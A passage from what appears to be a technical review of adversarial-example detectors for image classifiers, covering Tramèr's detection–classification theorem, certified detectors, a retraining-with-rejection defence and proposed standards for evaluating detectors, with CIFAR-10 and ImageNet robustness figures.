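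Their main result on generative tasks is a proof that extra computing after the input arrives can help, based on a constructed task where such a defence succeeds and every fixed model with the same training budget fails. The task relies on cryptography, however, and has little in common with labelling photographs. Practical results for image defences are discouraging. Croce and colleagues (2022) tested several that adapt to each input and found that none improved on fixed defences and all took longer to run.

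### Certified detectors

A certified defence comes with a proof for each input it counts as safe. The proof shows that no change to that input within the budget can produce an undetected mistake. The defence's results therefore don't depend on how hard anyone tried to attack it, so certified defences allow a cleaner comparison of detection and classification.

On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier Tramèr considered had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, so the converse implies a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. A certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) reached 37% at 8/255 and runs efficiently. At the next level, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector 32% at 16/255. When robustness was proved rather than tested with attacks, detectors therefore handled only about twice the distance that classifiers did at similar accuracy. These accuracies are also far below the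 roughly 80% implied by the Mahalanobis and generative detectors.

The match is suggestive, but Tramèr cautions that the theorem means less for certified defenses. With unlimited computation, a defender could certify any robust classifier by checking every point around an input, so it would not be surprising if a slow certified classifier beat the fast ones.

Certification also makes the converse practical. A certified classifier becomes a detector if it rejects every input it can't certify. It will reject some safe inputs, because a fast certification method sometimes fails to certify them.

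### Using the theorem to build a defence

Most of the literature uses the theorem to question detectors. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) use its converse to build a detector in *Two Heads are Better than One*. In their setting, the defender may retrain the model on the unlabeled test inputs before answering. They prove that if retraining alone can handle a perturbation distance of $\epsilon$, combining it with rejection can handle $3\epsilon$. The proof assumes that the method finds a suitable classifier, which isn't guaranteed.

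The practical version trains on attacked versions of both training and test images, then rejects an input if a gradient search finds a different label within a quarter of the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, ordinary training on attacked images gave 44.8% robust accuracy, adding rejection gave 63.4%, and the full method gave 73.9%.

It is hard to tell how much each part contributes. A version that left the test images out of training still reached 72.5%, so most of the last gain probably comes from making the attacker commit to the inputs before the defender trains the final network. In a separate experiment on what appears to be the same network with rejection, the same kind of attack left only 45.8%, which would make rejection alone almost useless.

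Palumbo and colleagues also ran Tramèr's check and noted that 73.9% is below 79%. The 79% was only the best known result at 4/255, though they call it a theoretical upper bound. The theorem also assumes the detector is fixed before the attack, and theirs isn't.

### How to evaluate a detector

Tramèr asks authors to report robust accuracy with detection, so that readers can compare a detector directly with robust classifiers. That number overstates robustness if the attack is poorly suited to the detector, as standard attacks can be. In a separate experiment by Palumbo and colleagues, the network with rejection scored 59.2% under AutoAttack, over 13 points higher than under an attack that took rejection into account.

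Detectors built for other purposes often miss attacks. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 detectors that are added to a trained classifier to catch unfamiliar images. The attacks targeted only the classifier. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 under PGD at 4/255, nine of the 16 had AUROCs below 0.02, so they nearly always rated an attacked image as more normal than a clean one. Only two, both based on the Mahalanobis distance, detected attacks to some extent. The original Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.9995 for PGD, but 0.53 for FGSM and 0.49 for DeepFool, which is close to guessing.

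Lorenz and colleagues propose evaluating detectors at four levels:

1. Use strong attacks with standard settings. FGSM is too weak.
2. Test on larger data and networks than CIFAR-10 and a small ResNet.
3. Plan for countermeasures, such as an attacker who approximates gradients that the detector hides.
4. Test against adaptive attacks.

They ask every author for at least the first level and don't regard the fourth as the ultimate goal for detectors of unfamiliar images. That is reasonable for a detector meant to catch, say, photographs of an animal the classifier has never seen. But the first two levels aren't enough for a detector meant to stop attackers, because they measure only oblivious attacks.
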